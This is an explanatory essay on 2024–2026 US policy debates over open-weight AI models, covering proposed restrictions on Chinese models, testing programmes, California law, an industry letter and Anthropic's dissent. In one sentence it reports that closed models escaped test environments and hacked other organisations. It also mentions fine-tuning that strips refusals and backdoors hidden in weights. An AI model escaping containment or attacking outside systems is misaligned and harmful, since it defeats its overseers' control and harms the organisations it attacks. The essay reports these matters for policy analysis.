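In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, advised President Biden against restricting the open-weight models then available. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for future models. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

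The debate in 2026 was mainly about China. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, citing Axios, reports that the Commerce Department had drafted rules on Chinese open models by summer 2025, but advisers who favoured lighter regulation blocked them. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology policy office, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's model Fable and evading export controls on Nvidia chips. The Straits Times' *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* reports that the Commerce Department was investigating Chinese firms' use of these chips, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions.

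Officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* reports, citing the New York Times, that the administration held back for the time being after an industry outcry and focused on making American models more competitive. But a source told Axios that the government was pursuing a slower approach through procurement rules, threats of sanctions and public pressure on companies that use Chinese models.

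OpenAI strategist Dean W. Ball had predicted something similar. He wrote that the government could create enough legal uncertainty to make banks and other regulated businesses avoid Chinese models, but that it probably should not scare the largest cloud companies away from hosting them, because startups would then turn to less trustworthy hosts.

A ban would also have required officials to decide whether derivatives, such as an American company's fine-tune of Qwen, counted as Chinese models. By early 2026, most new fine-tunes and adapters were based on Qwen models, and the lineage information on the Hub would often have been too incomplete to help officials decide.

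### Federal testing and state law

President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that outlined a voluntary programme for reviewing the most advanced models. On 4 August, officials told American companies that the programme would not cover their Chinese rivals' open-weight models, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The article also mentions an exemption for open-weight models in general, so it is unclear whether American ones are exempt too.

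The government can still test Chinese models despite the exemption, because anyone can download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's help. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did this with DeepSeek's models in 2025. But a test after release comes too late to stop people from copying the weights. Only the developer can provide a model for testing before release.

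National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross opposed going beyond a voluntary programme. He said regulation would harm the industry and be out of date within 48 hours of being approved. He added that the administration nevertheless wanted to support American open models.

California's law on the most powerful models, signed in September 2025, applies to developers who use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, whether or not they publish the weights. That total includes later fine-tuning by the same developer. Somebody who fine-tunes another company's model is covered only if they use that much computation themselves. Developers covered by the law must publish a report on each new model and notify the state of serious safety incidents, and the largest companies must also publish a safety framework.

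California's threshold is ten times the EU's. By the same estimate, Kimi K3.1 Pro would reach it only after about 160 trillion tokens, so the model probably counts as having systemic risk under EU law but falls outside California's law. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have gone further on derivatives. It would have made a fine-tuner responsible for a modified version of a covered model, but only if the fine-tuner spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is about 2.6 million times as much as the *FinLoRA* run.

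### The industry letter and Anthropic's position

American companies responded to the talk of a ban in two letters. In the first, published by the Little Tech Association on 22 July 2026, 179 startups argued that blocking foreign models would raise their costs and protect the largest American AI companies. The industry letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), followed two days later and asked the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

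Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the launch version of the letter, has 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face, Arena and Arcee, which makes mergekit. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Amazon, the quantization publisher Unsloth and the maker of LM Studio. None of the main Chinese model developers is on the list.

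Although Google and OpenAI sell mostly closed models, both signed the letter over the first weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). OpenAI's signature was more surprising because, only days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described it and Anthropic as sharing a position against open models. OpenAI could sign without giving up its complaints about Chinese rivals, because the signatories also supported legal measures against unlawful copying of closed models.

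Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) identifies Anthropic as the only leading AI developer that declined to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a 27 July post on the company's position that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed with the signatories that they widen access, strengthen some kinds of competition and give customers more control.

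Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government could build the most powerful AI and use it for military superiority or repression. This risk does not depend on whether the developer publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model might be a secret one. His second worry is misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open models may be riskier here because developers cannot easily add safeguards or monitor use, and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". But he thinks banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

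He proposed instead that the United States keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and deter companies from distilling American models on an industrial scale. He also proposed mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Neither side asked for a ban on open weights, and both wanted action against unlawful distillation. The signatories said that open models make it easier to develop safeguards and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, while Amodei thought the opposite was at least as likely. His main proposal for reducing misuse was mandatory tests, which the signatories did not ask for.

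The companies in this dispute also had money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft rents out computers. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the New York Times that the fight was mostly about money and market power.

### Arguments for releasing weights

**Outside scrutiny.** The signatories of the industry letter argue that open weights let many researchers find and fix weaknesses, while outsiders may not notice when a closed model fails. Much of the research on how models lose safety training supports the first claim. Ma, Choudhary, O'Brien and their colleagues all needed to change or merge weights for their experiments.

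However, finding a weakness in open weights does not fix the copies people already have. The developer of a closed model can correct it for every user at once. A developer could also let selected researchers study closed weights under supervision. That would allow much of the same research, but the developer would decide who could do it and might refuse its critics.

**Competition.** Startups want cheaper models, and open ones limit what closed developers can charge. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competitors. Amodei answers that testing rules could exempt less capable models, including those from startups and universities. This would protect most people who make derivatives, but not a small company such as Moonshot whose models compete with the best. In letters to lawmakers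 earlier in 2026, Amodei's company, Anthropic, also accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. If that is true, part of the competition depends on copying, but the accusation is about training and would apply equally if the companies had kept their weights private.

A company with its own copy of a model does not depend on the developer's prices or capacity, and it keeps control of any fine-tune it makes. Most companies can use the largest models only through a host, so their independence with those models is only partial. Users of Qwen or Kimi also depend on the developer for the next version, and they may have no way to find a backdoor hidden in the weights. But they can usually switch hosts or keep using an old version, which customers of a closed model often cannot do.

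**Little added risk.** This argument compares the world after a release with the world without it:

added risk = risk if the developer publishes the weights − risk if it does not

A model that gives dangerous instructions may add little risk if attackers can already find them through a search engine or another open model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned this idea into a framework in 2024. They ask researchers to specify the threat and the existing risk and defences, then show how much risk open models add and how easily people could defend against that added risk. They found that most studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps. OpenAI used a similar comparison before it released gpt-oss.

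OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that a series of small increases can add up to a large one. If ten developers in turn each publish a model 5 per cent more useful to an attacker than the best open model before it, the last will be 63 per cent more useful than the best open model before the series began. A fixed limit on dangerous capabilities would catch this increase if researchers could measure those capabilities well enough to set one.

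### Arguments against releasing the most capable weights

Amodei argues against unrestricted release because the developer cannot recall the weights, monitor how people use them or stop users from undoing the safeguards. The industry letter's signatories concede that published weights are beyond the developer's control and that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse". The experiments on fine-tuning also support Amodei's last point, since refusals were easy to remove.

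Supporters of release point out that keeping weights private does not make a model safe. People can steal the weights of closed models or trick the models into answering harmful requests. In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their closed models had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. But the two companies could stop the models, investigate the incidents and change their safeguards. If someone else ran an open-weight model that did the same, its developer could only publish advice and a better version.

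Monitoring can also fail, since the developer of a closed model may miss an attacker who splits a task into harmless-looking parts or opens many accounts. But monitoring can still make misuse slower and riskier. This matters most for people with little skill or money, who might struggle to run a large open-weight model but could easily use a hosted one without safeguards.

Besides training models to refuse dangerous requests, developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, which held up better than other defences in experiments on small models. Amodei also mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separate modules. He does not rule out that such methods could make open models safe enough, and wants to settle the question by testing.

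Mandatory tests face two practical problems. First, a developer in another country could ignore them and publish its weights, so Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation is possible because biological weapons threaten China as well. Second, testers have to estimate what attackers will be able to do with better fine-tuning methods several years later, and if they wrongly pass a model, its released weights cannot be withdrawn.

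The signatories' best answer to concerns about misuse is that defenders need capable models too. A hospital or small software company can use an open model to look for flaws in its own systems without sending private code to a supplier. Hugging Face claims that open models can outperform commercial ones at cyber defence, though it hosts open models and so has an interest in promoting them.

Whether access helps defenders more than attackers probably depends on the threat. Defenders may be able to fix a software flaw within days of finding it, although many users install updates late. Biological defence is much slower. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a vaccine would take years to develop and distribute even in the best case. An argument for release based on cybersecurity therefore does not apply to biology.

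### How far do open models lag behind closed ones?

Estimates in 2026 put the lag at a few months:

| Source | Date | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, a research institute | May | 4 months | General capabilities |
| UK AI Security Institute | July | 4 to 7 months | Cyber tasks |
| Hugging Face | November | 2 to 5 months | Open and closed models |

aicentral, in *What "Open-Weight AI" Means*, reports that Epoch's figure held steady during the first half of 2026. The three estimates have different sources and cover different abilities, so the lower figures in November do not show that the lag was shrinking. An average can also hide a larger gap in a particular field. Contamination could make open models look closer than they are.

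The lag may depend partly on distillation. Amodei argues that distilling American models brings Chinese developers to within a few months of the leaders, even with fewer chips. If he is right, closed developers could lengthen the lag by detecting distillation or delaying public access to their best models. Those steps would have less effect if Chinese developers rely more on their own research.

A short lag between open and closed models strengthens the arguments about competition and independence. A business that chooses an open model gives up only a few months of progress, and many tasks do not need the newest model. If the lag were three years, open models would put much less pressure on the prices of the best closed ones.

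It also makes the risks more urgent. In April 2026, Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was very good at finding software vulnerabilities, and strictly limited access to it. If the UK institute's estimate applied to this skill, open-weight models would be expected to match Mythos between August and November 2026. Anthropic's restrictions would give defenders four to seven months to fix flaws before anyone could download a similar model. That is enough time to update a lot of software, but far too little to develop and distribute a new vaccine.

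The lag affects the argument that a release adds little risk less directly. That argument usually compares a new open model with existing open ones, so the improvement over those models matters more than the distance to closed models. But a steady lag means that open models are improving as fast as closed ones. A comparison from one year may therefore be a poor guide to a model released the next.

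A short lag also weakens the case for restricting a single developer or country. If a rival would soon publish an equally capable model, withholding the weights delays misuse by only a few months, and users lose the benefits in the meantime. This is a reason for international testing and a weakness of any ban that covers only American companies. The argument is weaker if only one or two developers can build such a model, because each developer's decision then has a much larger effect on what attackers can download.

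Developers of the most capable models have good reason to test them first and publish the weights later. Waiting a few months keeps their options open, because they can't take back weights once they are published. In the meantime, they can offer the model through an API and see how people misuse it, and researchers can test fine-tuned versions. Results from closed models also give early warning of what open models may be able to do a few months later. The case for waiting is much weaker for small models and for models that add nothing to what attackers can already download. Nearly all fine-tunes and merges on the Hub belong to the second group.
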